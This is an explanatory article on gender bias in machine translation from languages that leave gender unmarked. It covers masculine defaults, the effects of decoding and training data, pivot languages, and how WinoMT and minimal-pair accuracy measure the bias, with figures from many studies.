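# Gender bias in machine translation from languages that leave gender unmarked, and whether images can correct it

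## What does it mean for a source language to leave gender unmarked?

A sentence is gender-unmarked when its wording does not show the gender of its referent, the linguistic term for the person a noun or pronoun picks out. If the target language needs "he" or "she", or a masculine or feminine noun, the translation system has to add a gender that the original lacks. It usually chooses the masculine, or whichever gender fits a stereotype. Gender bias in machine translation is a systematic lean towards one gender in the words a system chooses for people, and it is easiest to see in these cases.

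In Turkish, the standard example, the pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so *O bir doktor* can be translated as "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". For years Google Translate displayed only one of these. In *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, Google (2018) acknowledged that its single translations leaned masculine for "doctor" and feminine for "nurse", and it began to show both versions for Turkish. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Google Translate and DeepL still translated the Finnish *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja* as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", although both sentences use the same pronoun, *hän*.

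A translation from English into Spanish has to mark gender on more words. "The doctor is tired" becomes *el doctor está cansado* for a man and *la doctora está cansada* for a woman. The article, noun and adjective all mark gender, so correcting a wrong guess means changing all three.

### Three kinds of language

The survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts languages by how much gender marking they require and illustrates the difference with the sentence "He/She is a good friend".

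| Type | Examples | Where a person's gender shows | The sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderless | Turkish, Finnish | A few word pairs, such as Finnish *sisko* (sister) and *veli* (brother) | *O iyi bir arkadaş* |
| Gendered pronouns only | English, Danish | "He" and "she", plus some nouns such as "actress" | He is a good friend / She is a good friend |
| Grammatical gender | Spanish, Arabic | Nouns and the words that agree with them, such as articles and adjectives | *Él es un buen amigo* / *Ella es una buena amiga* |

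The grammar of a genderless language does not require speakers to mention gender, but they can when they want to. Hungarian *doktornő*, for instance, is "doctor" with a suffix that means "woman". *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, Siewierska's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), lists 254 languages out of 378 with no gender distinctions in pronouns that stand as separate words. Some of those 254 may mark gender elsewhere, on verbs for example, so the figure is not a count of fully genderless languages.

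The difficulty arises whenever the target language requires more gender marking than the source provides. A system translating from Turkish into English has to choose the gender of pronouns. From English into Italian, it has to choose the gender of nouns, articles, adjectives and participles, and from Turkish into Italian, it has to choose for all of these. A system translating from Spanish into Turkish doesn't have to make this choice, and the translation loses most of the gender information.

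Language type is only a rough guide, though, because grammatical-gender languages have gender-unmarked sentences too. Italian speakers usually omit the subject pronoun, and some Italian adjectives have one form for both genders. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in translations, gives *sensibili* ("sensitive") as an example. The singular *è sensibile* can mean "he is sensitive" or "she is sensitive", so, as with Turkish *o*, a system translating it into English lacks the information needed to choose between "he" and "she".

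Japanese speakers often leave out the subject, so a sentence about a doctor may contain no pronoun, and English grammar then forces the translator to add one. A personal blog post, *The gender of Japanese doctors* (2024), shows Google Translate turning such a sentence into "he is a famous doctor", without offering an alternative, and choosing "she" for a nurse. The post reports only one user's experience, but it illustrates how a translation can contain a pronoun that the original lacks.

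First-person sentences raise the problem even between languages whose speakers always use a pronoun. The English sentence "I am happy" doesn't mark the speaker's gender, but an Italian man says *sono contento* and an Italian woman says *sono contenta*. *Gender marking in the first-person singular* (Berg, 2023) found 115 languages that mark the speaker's gender somewhere in the first person, on pronouns, possessives, adjectives or verbs. Berg remarks that such marking seems pointless at first sight, since a speaker's sex is normally obvious. However, a translation system that receives only text has no access to the speaker's face or voice.

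### Where the missing gender might be found

A sentence can show a person's gender even when the noun for that person is neutral. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019), which introduced the WinoMT test set, includes the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The noun "doctor" is unmarked, but "her" refers to the doctor. The pronoun is a gender cue, meaning any information that shows the referent's gender. A Spanish translation with the masculine *el doctor* contradicts the cue and is an error. Men can be misgendered too. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) gives an example in which "housekeeper" is translated into Italian as the feminine *la governante*, although the English sentence refers to the housekeeper as "he".

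Some gender cues require more inference. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025), a test of translation from genderless languages, includes an Indonesian sentence in which Isabella likes sport, Ali likes music, and *dia* ("he" or "she") wants to become a professional athlete. It counts "she" as the correct translation because Isabella, who likes sport, is more likely to be the one with that ambition. This also assumes that Isabella is a woman, and researchers disagree about whether to infer gender from a name. Rescigno and colleagues label people known only by name as ambiguous, since naming customs vary between cultures and a name may not match the pronouns its bearer uses. They make an exception for well-known public figures whose gender they can verify. Whether a sentence contains a gender cue is therefore partly a matter of convention, and test sets may differ on it.

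In other cases the sentence has no cue but its surroundings do. "I was born in Mumbai" needs *nato* or *nata* in Italian, and a recording of the speaker might help to settle which. An earlier sentence might name "my sister, the surgeon", or a photograph might accompany the text. The person's gender is known in these cases, so a translation with the wrong gender misgenders them. Whether the system is at fault depends on what it received. If its input included the earlier sentence, the recording or the picture, then ignoring it is the same failure as ignoring "her". If the input was only the bare sentence, the output is still wrong for the person concerned, but the system could not have worked out the right gender from the words. Researchers have mostly studied this second situation. Of the 133 papers that Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues reviewed, 118 worked on single sentences.

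A sentence is gender-ambiguous when its text contains no cue to a person's gender and more than one gendered translation is correct. In *Rebecca*, for example, Daphne du Maurier never reveals whether the cook is a man or a woman, so the translators who put the novel into five grammatical-gender languages had to choose, and either choice was acceptable. Savoldi and colleagues cite this case in their 2021 survey as an extreme version of the problem a machine faces. A related ambiguity arises in a Finnish example from Zahraei and Emami, where a sentence about a king and a queen is followed by "*Hän* is helpful and kind". Both people's genders are known, but it is unclear which of them *hän* refers to.

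### When a choice becomes a bias

If both translations of an ambiguous sentence are correct, a system that writes the masculine one has made no mistake. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos et al., 2025) gives the example of translating "the actor" into French. Without context, *l'acteur* and *l'actrice* are equally valid, and neither is biased or unbiased on its own. A system's tendency toward one gender becomes visible only across many translations.

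In one example sentence, a doctor, a plumber, a CEO, a nurse, a cleaner and a secretary walk into a bar. A target language with masculine and feminine forms for each of the six allows 64 combinations, all of them correct. Google Translate's Greek version made the doctor, the CEO and the plumber men, and the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner women. A simple count would show perfect balance, with three of each, so a test of bias has to check which occupations got which forms as well as the totals.

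In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues define a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others, a definition they take from the computer ethicists Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. This includes a masculine default, where the system picks masculine forms whenever it has no cue, and stereotype-following, where it picks the gender that people associate with the job. It also includes errors that affect one gender more than another when a cue is present.

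Rescigno and colleagues use "error" for a translation that contradicts a gender cue and "bias" for the uneven treatment of ambiguous referents. They had two systems translate English sentences from TED talks into Italian. TowerLLM, a large language model tuned for translation, gave 215 ambiguous referents a masculine form and 35 a feminine one. For mBART, a multilingual translation model, the split was 221 to 29. Choosing at random would have given about 125 of each. Errors were much rarer but also favoured the masculine. mBART used masculine forms for 25 women and feminine forms for 2 men, while TowerLLM used masculine forms for 8 women and feminine forms for no men. A single linguist labelled the data, so individual labels are open to dispute, but masculine forms outnumbered feminine ones by more than six to one in both systems, so the imbalance would remain even if many labels were corrected.

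A system's choices can be judged against an even split between masculine and feminine or against the actual share of women in each occupation. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compare their results with both. The standard matters for a profession such as nursing, where a system that always writes the feminine is far from an even split but much closer to the makeup of the workforce.

Speakers of Spanish and Italian use the masculine generically, for mixed groups and for people in general, and the Real Academia Española, which sets norms for Spanish, has defended the practice. A masculine translation might therefore be defended as neutral, but Rescigno and colleagues reject that argument for their purposes and label such forms as masculine. Some evidence supports them. The 2025 review by Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues cites research in which generic masculines lead readers to picture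 the typical human as a man. The argument also fails to explain why systems translate "nurse" as feminine, since a neutral masculine would apply to nurses too. Neutral wording does exist, such as singular "they" in English or experimental endings like Spanish *profesore*, but acceptance varies. Zahraei and Emami avoided "they" in their reference translations because it can also be plural, and used "one" instead, which sounds less natural ("One is helpful and kind").

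### What the bias costs the people it affects

A woman who machine-translates her biography may have to change every noun and adjective that describes her, while a man can often leave the text alone. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this difference by asking 88 people to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators, and the rest were Italian high-school students. Participants edited every sentence in two rounds, one to make the people in it women and one to make them men, and no participant saw the same sentence in both. Because both rounds started from the same text, any consistent gap in effort came from the gender the editor had to produce.

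Across six experiments of 250 sentences each, editors took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes to produce the feminine versions and 1 hour 8 minutes to produce the masculine ones. They had to change 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine and 64 to make them masculine. The feminine versions needed about three times as many edits relative to the length of the text. For Italian, professional editors worked on three sets of sentences, and the gap depended on whether the English contained a gender cue.

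| English sentences, translated into Italian | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edited, feminine | Edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies, cue in the sentence | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| TED talks, first person, no cue | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Wikipedia biographies, no cue | 2 h 38 min | 0 h 57 min | 243 | 70 |

The sets differ in sentence length and in how many gendered words they contain, so only times in the same row can be compared fairly. Feminine versions took 36 per cent longer than masculine ones even when the source contained "she". They took nearly three times as long in the set full of job titles, where the source gave no cue to gender. The students' gap on that last set was wider, at 2 hours 8 minutes for the feminine versions against 29 minutes for the masculine, apparently because they changed little except the gendered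 words, while the professionals also polished the prose.

Every sentence in the study mentioned at least one person whose gender had to show in the translation. That is a good match for CVs and biographies, but text that rarely refers to people would need less of the extra editing. The study also covered only one system, and only English as the source. At a typical market rate, with pay that rises with the amount of editing, correcting the Italian text cost €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine. Where translators earn a flat rate per word, the client pays €177.30 for either version, and the translator does the additional work on the feminine one unpaid.

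## How does a translation system choose a gender the source does not give?

A neural translation system writes a translation from left to right, one word or piece of a word at a time. It has no separate step for working out whether a person is a man or a woman, so the words it picks determine the gender.

Take "The doctor is tired", translated into Spanish. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the English sentence into lists of numbers, one list for each word, and each list also reflects the words around it. Another part, the decoder, combines these numbers with the Spanish written so far and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At the start there is no Spanish yet, and most of the probability goes to *el* and *la*. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it reaches a marker for the end of the sentence. The probability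 of a whole translation is the product of the steps:

P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × P(word 3 | source, words 1 and 2) × …

A large language model translates in nearly the same way. It usually has no separate encoder. The instruction and the English sentence form the beginning of a text, and the model continues that text in Spanish, again by scoring each possible next word. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that two such models also favoured the masculine, choosing it about 85 per cent of the time when the sentence had no gender cue.

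The first gendered word a system writes largely determines the gender of the words that follow. A system writing from left to right often reaches the article before the noun, which *FairTranslate* (2025), a French test set, calls the "donor" of gender in a sentence. In Spanish, once the system has written *la*, the forms *doctora* and *cansada* become far more likely than *doctor* and *cansado*, because sentences that mix the two genders are rare in the training text. A manual check of three speech translation systems in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) found that nouns and their modifiers always agreed in Italian and French, even when the gender was wrong. Words without a grammatical link could differ in gender. In one French example, two of the systems wrote the correct feminine *chercheuse* ("researcher") alongside an incorrect masculine *professeur*.

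An early choice can even override a cue that comes later. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) gives the example "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty". The paper's German system wrote the masculine *den Entwickler* for the developer and then translated "she" as *er* ("he"). *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents a toolkit for tracing which words influence a model's output, examines a similar error in Dutch. For "The teacher loses her job", a model wrote *leraar*, a male teacher, and then gave *zijn* ("his") a probability of 0.65. Replacing *leraar* with the neutral *leerkracht* made the correct *haar* ("her") more likely. The Dutch test covers only one sentence, but it fits the German case, since the decoder conditions on its own earlier words as well as on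 the source.

### From a preference to a rule

Suppose a trained system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the masculine form of "doctor" and 0.3 to the feminine, and it translates 100 sentences, each about a doctor of unstated gender. If it samples, drawing each word at random according to the probabilities, about 30 of the translations will use the feminine form. If it always picks the more likely form, none will. The difference comes only from the decoding method, the procedure for turning probabilities into text.

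Always taking the most likely form also hides how strong the preference was. A system with a masculine probability of 0.51 produces the same 100 male doctors as one with 0.99. Likewise, if "nurse" has a feminine probability of 0.6, all 100 nurses become women. Many systems use a setting between this rule and plain sampling. They sample at a reduced "temperature", which exaggerates the differences between probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so 0.7 and 0.3 become roughly 0.84 and 0.16.

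Sarti and colleagues found this pattern in a real system. They put 49 Turkish occupations into the template *O bir …* ("he/she is a …") and translated the sentences into English. The translations used "she" for only 5 of the 49. The system's probabilities for "she" and "he" were much more graded, and the balance between them tracked the percentage of women in each job in US labour statistics, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.44. Users who see only the translations get almost none of that information.

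Most dedicated translation systems use beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step and outputs the best-scoring one. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling for German to English. Where the human translation had "she", sampling recovered it in 35 per cent of cases and beam search in 4 per cent. Beam search also replaced "she" and "her" with masculine pronouns more often, and never replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. Beam search may have missed some uses of "she" because its model was undertrained. The researchers stopped training it after a third of a pass through the data to give both methods the same BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations.

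Their results with fully trained models are better evidence. From German or French into English, beam search shifted pronouns towards the masculine. From English into German, it shifted them towards *sie*, which can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is therefore more common in German text. So beam search favours whatever is already more frequent, not the masculine in particular. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) found the same tendency in sentence structure, which has nothing to do with gender. The gap between beam search and sampling was widest for patterns that sampling produced about 40 to 50 per cent of the time. This roughly matches the doctor example, since a near-even split has the most variety to lose.

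Sampling does little to solve this problem. Roberts and colleagues' fully trained model scored 14 BLEU points higher with search than with sampling, which explains why developers prefer search. Sampling is also unlikely to produce a form that has almost no probability in the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) reports drawing 128 translations of an ambiguous sentence about a mechanic from OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models. Every translation used a masculine noun, whatever the target language. If each draw had a 3 per cent chance of being feminine, the chance of getting no feminine forms in 128 draws would be only about 2 per cent.

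### What the training text contains

The probabilities come from the training text, mostly sentences paired with human translations, in which men appear more often than women. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) sampled four Spanish–English collections widely used for training and had GPT-4 Turbo pick out the Spanish nouns and pronouns that referred to people. In one sample of 1,000 sentences from European Parliament debates, 541 of these words were masculine and 136 feminine. The ratio was about 4 to 1 in the debates and between 5 and 6 to 1 in news.

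Derner and colleagues counted words such as "he", "man", "she" and "woman" in the English side of the same texts, and found masculine-to-feminine ratios from about 1 to 1 up to 3.4 to 1. The two methods differ, so the gap between the languages is only approximate. Grammar explains part of it. "The doctors" adds nothing to an English count, but its usual Spanish translation, *los doctores*, counts as masculine even if half the doctors are women. The training data for a system that translates from English therefore contains masculine forms for many people whose gender is not given in the English.

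First-person sentences in training data also skew towards male speakers. *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) identified the speakers in the European Parliament data and found that men had spoken 67.39 per cent of the English–French sentences. When a system is trained on these debates, its French examples of "I am happy" will more often have a masculine adjective.

Overall counts of gendered words can be misleading, however. Saunders and Byrne counted English training sentences with gendered words and found 2.4 masculine sentences per feminine one in their German data, but only 1.1 in their Spanish data, which came from the United Nations. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the Spanish system still produced more than six masculine translations for each feminine one. The near-balance in the training data came largely from phrases such as "violence against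 women" and "empower women", which don't help a system learn the feminine forms of job titles. The count also depends on the subject matter of the text. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023) counted nouns for people in 55 languages and found that 16 languages leaned masculine in all three datasets, while the gender balance in 14 changed drastically from one dataset to another.

If masculine forms are more common overall, a system would be expected to default to the masculine. In an extreme case from July 2016, Davis (2016, *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*) tried "The girls sang a song and they danced" on Google Translate, Bing and Yandex. All three translated "they" into French as the masculine *ils*, although the only people in the sentence were girls. Davis could not construct any English sentence that produced a feminine plural pronoun in any language. He reasoned that the masculine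 plural is almost certainly more common because speakers use it for mixed groups as well as for men, so a system that can't work out who "they" are does best by guessing it.

A system that produces "she is a nurse" must have learned which gender goes with which occupation, because general frequency of this kind can't explain the "she". *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) lists 17 job titles that at least three of four systems translated from Turkish into English with "she". Six are nursing jobs, and others include beautician, makeup artist, housekeeping aide and bridal gown fitter. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis, 2020) illustrates the mechanism with "The secretary asked for details". Latvian has *sekretārs* for a man and *sekretāre* for a woman, and without further information a system picks the one it has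 seen most often as a translation of "secretary", which is often the stereotypical one.

The two tendencies interact. Suppose a training text mentions four men for every woman, and women in it are ten times as likely as men to be nurses. The text then contains ten female nurses for every four male ones, so a system that picks the most likely pronoun will always write "she" for a nurse. If women are only twice as likely as men to be librarians, the text contains two female librarians for every four male ones, and the system will always write "he", even though the text associates the job with women. An occupation needs a strong feminine association to overcome the general surplus of men, which may be why "she" appeared for so few of the 49 Turkish jobs.

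Studies of finished translations show both a general preference for masculine forms and the influence of gender stereotypes. Zahraei and Emami found that every model they tested favoured "he" overall, but that the ratio of "he" to "she" was two to three times higher in traditionally masculine contexts than in feminine ones. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), a study of Basque, likewise concludes that translations reflect the real gender make-up of occupations only to a limited extent and systematically overuse masculine forms. The masculine preference also affects how systems handle gender cues. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* found that a masculine pronoun easily overrides a stereotypically female job, but a feminine pronoun overrides a stereotypically male job less easily.

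A strong masculine default can also conceal stereotypes. Researchers often measure stereotyping as the difference in accuracy between people in jobs typical of their gender and people in untypical ones. Saunders and Byrne's Spanish system had a difference of only 2 percentage points because it translated almost everyone as a man. It was right about male doctors and male nurses and wrong about female doctors and female nurses, so its accuracy was similar for typical and untypical jobs. A change that makes a system write more feminine forms may therefore worsen its stereotyping score by revealing stereotypes that the masculine default had hidden.

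### Do longer feminine words matter?

Translation systems store frequent words whole and build rarer ones from pieces called subwords. *Doctor* might be a single piece and *doctora* two. Since the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, a system may be less likely to produce the longer form.

Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, tested this with translations of 40 professions into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Feminine forms split into more pieces, and forms that went against the stereotype did too, to a lesser degree. The more a profession's stereotypical and non-stereotypical forms differed in number of pieces, the more they differed in accuracy, with correlations of about 0.4 in strength. However, rare words are more likely to be split and harder to translate correctly.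 After accounting for how often each form appeared in the training data, the researchers found no significant effect of splitting in any of the three languages, though with only 45 to 67 pairs of words per language they could have missed a small effect.

Eluz and colleagues also tried changing each factor directly. They trained the systems further on equal numbers of "He is the …" and "She is the …" sentences, adjusting only the numbers that represent each vocabulary entry. This made the systems more accurate on gender and narrowed the gap between men and women. Adding the profession names to the vocabulary as whole words brought little extra benefit in German, where it lowered the BLEU score by more than two points, and made the Hebrew results worse. Profession names therefore seem to be split mostly because they are rare. The balanced training increased the stereotyping score for German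 and Spanish, which they take as a sign that the method may not be enough against stereotypes. Some of the increase could be the unmasking that Saunders and Byrne's result would predict.

### How systems lose a cue they were given

Sometimes the system itself removes the gender marking. Many language pairs have little translated text, so developers often translate through a third language, usually English. A Frenchwoman's *je suis fatiguée* becomes "I am tired", which no longer shows that the speaker is a woman, so the system has to guess her gender when it translates the English into Italian.

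Cabrera and Niehues (2023), in *Gender Lost In Translation*, measured the loss between French and Italian, using sentences from TED talks that always showed the gender in the source language. They trained the same kind of model with English, German or Spanish as the connecting language. The table gives the percentage of gendered words describing the speaker that the models translated in the correct form.

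| Route between French and Italian | Feminine correct | Masculine correct |
|---|---|---|
| Through English | 19.2 | 48.7 |
| Through German | 18.4 | 49.8 |
| Through Spanish | 29.4 | 45.7 |
| Direct, model trained with English | 20.2 | 48.2 |

The percentages are low partly because a correct synonym counted as a miss, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. Translating through Spanish raised feminine accuracy considerably, because Spanish marks gender on adjectives much as French and Italian do. German also has grammatical gender, but an adjective after "I am" doesn't change (*ich bin müde*), so German preserves little information about the speaker's gender. When the sentence was about someone else, as in "my dad felt alienated", English kept the gender cue, and feminine accuracy through English rose to 39.8 per cent.

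In the last row of the table, a model that translated directly, without writing any English in between, did hardly better for women than one that went through English. Its training had paired every other language only with English, which was apparently enough to weaken its handling of gender. Pivoting through English removes the gender cue, so the model's existing preference determines the gender. In first-person sentences with no job title, that preference is the masculine default.

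The design of a multilingual system also affects how well it retains gender cues. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020) compares two designs trained on the same data, one with a single encoder and decoder for all languages and one with a separate pair for each language. It tests both on WinoMT, where a pronoun shows the person's gender. A system that always chose the masculine would score about 47 per cent. From English into Spanish, the shared design scored 44.8 per cent and the separate design 57.9; into German, they scored 51.7 and 65.5. The separate encoders' representations of "the" and the job title also contained more information about the person's gender, which suggests that more of the pronoun's meaning had reached those words.

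The separate design's advantage depended on the training languages. Those results come from systems that also learned Russian, and for Russian itself the shared design was slightly ahead. Without Russian in the training data, the separate design's lead shrank to under three points in every language. In Spanish, its stereotyping score was also higher, at 21.5 against 6.8 for the shared design, as expected of a system that no longer translated nearly everyone as a man.

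Developers also simplify models to make them faster. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects gender bias, using short sentences that state the gender outright, such as "My sister is a physician". They tried greedy search, which follows only the most likely word at each step, and decoders with fewer layers. They also tried a form of attention (the mechanism by which the decoder weighs earlier words) that needs less computation, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision.

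| English to German | Standard model | Greedy search only | All speed-ups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding time | 3,653 s | 2,505 s | 733 s |
| BLEU | 27.2 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| Correct, men in typically male jobs | 74.2% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Correct, women in typically female jobs | 57.5% | 51.5% | 46.3% |
| Correct, men in typically female jobs | 52.3% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Correct, women in typically male jobs | 31.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% |

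The fastest version lost 9 per cent of its BLEU score and more than half of its accuracy for women in typically male jobs, so a developer who checked only BLEU would have missed most of the damage. Greedy search did the least harm of any speed-up, which makes sense because beam search already looks for the most probable translation. When the researchers applied each change separately, the attention method that needed less computation did the most harm, lowering accuracy for women in typically male jobs from 31.6 to 23.9 per cent.

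Scores fell for both men and women in typically female jobs, so neither a stronger masculine default nor a stronger reliance on stereotypes can explain the result alone. The first would have raised the score for men in those jobs, and the second would have raised it for women. Some of the loss may reflect a general decline in translation quality, since a translation that contained neither expected form also counted against the system, but the score for men in typically male jobs fell by only about four points.

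## What do WinoMT and similar test sets measure?

WinoMT, one of the most widely used tests of gender in machine translation, measures whether a system uses a gender cue that the sentence already contains. Stanovsky and colleagues built it from Winogender and WinoBias, two collections of English sentences that other researchers had written to test coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. In a typical sentence, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and the pronoun is a cue to the developer's gender. The sentence contains no cue to the designer's gender, and the standard scoring ignores the designer.

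WinoMT has 3,888 sentences. The pronoun shows that the main person is a man in 1,826 of them and a woman in 1,822, and the other 240 are neutral. So only one gender is correct in 94 per cent of the sentences. Test sets that leave out the gender cue, such as the Basque one in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, instead measure which gender a system chooses by default.

### How a translation becomes a score

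Scoring does not require a human reference translation. The system under test first translates every sentence. A program called fast_align then pairs each English word with its counterpart in the translation, which locates the word for "developer". A grammatical analyser for the target language labels that word masculine or feminine, and a script compares the label with the "gold" gender, which is the gender of the English pronoun. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the two match.

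A second score, ΔG, is the gap in F1 between men and women. F1 combines precision and recall. For men, precision is the share of masculine translations that are correct, and recall is the share of men who get a masculine translation. A system can reach perfect recall for men by making everyone masculine, but this lowers its precision. The third score, ΔS, is the stereotyping score mentioned earlier. US labour statistics determine which jobs count as typically male or female, so a sentence with a female nurse is stereotypical and one with a female doctor is anti-stereotypical.

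Accuracy = sentences with the correct gender ÷ all sentences

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ΔG = F1 for men − F1 for women

ΔS = score on stereotypical sentences − score on anti-stereotypical sentences

Both gaps should be close to zero. The 2019 paper describes ΔS as a difference in F1, but *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) points out that the published code uses accuracy. Later studies also differ in which measure they use, so their ΔS figures are only roughly comparable.

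Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems on up to eight target languages. Accuracy ranged from 28.9 per cent for SYSTRAN's Ukrainian to 74.1 per cent for Microsoft's German, and every system did better on stereotypical sentences in every language. The systems are now out of date, but their results show that translation systems can fail in different ways.

| System in 2019 | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
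|---|---|---|---|
| Google, English to French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| SYSTRAN, English to French | 45.0% | 44.0 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft, English to German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Google, English to Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 |

SYSTRAN's French translations mostly show a masculine default. Microsoft's German translations handled men and women equally well overall, but did much worse when someone had a job untypical for their gender.

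Adding "pretty" before each woman's job and "handsome" before each man's raised Google Translate's accuracy from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 per cent in Russian. The pronoun already showed the gender in these sentences, so a system that used it properly would have gained nothing from the adjective.

Scores rose quickly after that. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, ran the test on entries to an annual translation competition. The best Czech system, trained on whole documents, reached 83.6 per cent accuracy but still had a ΔS of 22.7. Across the competition, more accurate systems tended to have larger stereotype gaps, which fits the earlier point that a strong masculine default can hide stereotypes.

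### Why half right can mean that the cue had no effect

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ only in that one has "he" and the other "she". Half the pairs are about typically male jobs and half about typically female ones.

A system that always writes the masculine gets all 100 "he" sentences right and all 100 "she" sentences wrong, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. Its precision for men is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67, against 0 for women. A system that only follows stereotypes also scores 50 per cent, because it gets the men right in the 50 male jobs and the women right in the 50 female jobs. Neither system uses the pronouns to choose a gender, and each gets exactly one sentence right in every pair.

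| Imaginary system | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 | 0% |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each sentence | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A system that chose gender by coin toss would show no gap on either ΔG or ΔS, even though it ignored the sentence. *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (2023) also notes that choosing gender at random would make a system look unbiased despite very poor coreference ability. Small values of ΔG and ΔS are therefore a good sign only when accuracy is high. Saunders and Byrne recommend also reporting the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, which should be close to one and is higher when a system defaults to the masculine.

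### Minimal pair accuracy

The last column of the table shows minimal pair accuracy, a measure that Chiara Manna's team at Tilburg University introduced in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* The team took 1,582 pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun and counted a pair as correct only if both translations had the right gender.

In one pair of sentences, an analyst consults a librarian "because she knows a lot about books" or "because he knows a lot about books". Three translation systems, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, all correctly wrote *la bibliotecaria* for the woman and *il bibliotecario* for the man. For "mechanic", all three wrote a masculine form even when the pronoun was "she", and never *la meccanica*.

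*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, the team's March 2026 follow-up, covers three related large language models. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase with instruction tuning, which here means additional training on instructions for translation tasks. All the figures below are for English to Italian.

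| Model | Accuracy | Men correct | Women correct | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

TowerInstruct chose the right gender in 58.6 per cent of sentences but adapted correctly to the pronoun in only 36.7 per cent of pairs. Llama 2 chose the right gender in 48.9 per cent of sentences, barely above the 47 per cent that a system would get by always using the masculine. That baseline is below 50 per cent because the 240 neutral sentences count as errors, which also limits any system that always chooses a gender to 94 per cent. OPUS-MT, Llama 2 and TowerBase all did worse on pairs than random guessing would, because their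 gender preferences were so strong that the pronoun seldom changed which gender they chose.

The results for the other pairs can be calculated from the scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Llama 2 got exactly one of the two sentences right in about 79 per cent of pairs, and neither in about 8 per cent. For TowerInstruct, the figures are about 52 and 11 per cent. Most of Llama 2's correct translations therefore came from pairs in which it got one gender right and the other wrong.

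These were mainly cases of a masculine default. In typically male jobs, Llama 2 chose the correct gender for 90.2 per cent of men and 9.9 per cent of women. In typically female jobs, it did so for 70.2 per cent of men and 39.5 per cent of women. A model needs to produce both forms to get a pair right, and Llama 2 rarely produced the feminine outside typically female jobs, so those jobs made up 73.4 per cent of its correct pairs. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between the two kinds of job. Its accuracy for women was more than twice Llama 2's, but its accuracy for men was eight percentage points lower, so part of the change was a shift from masculine to feminine forms.

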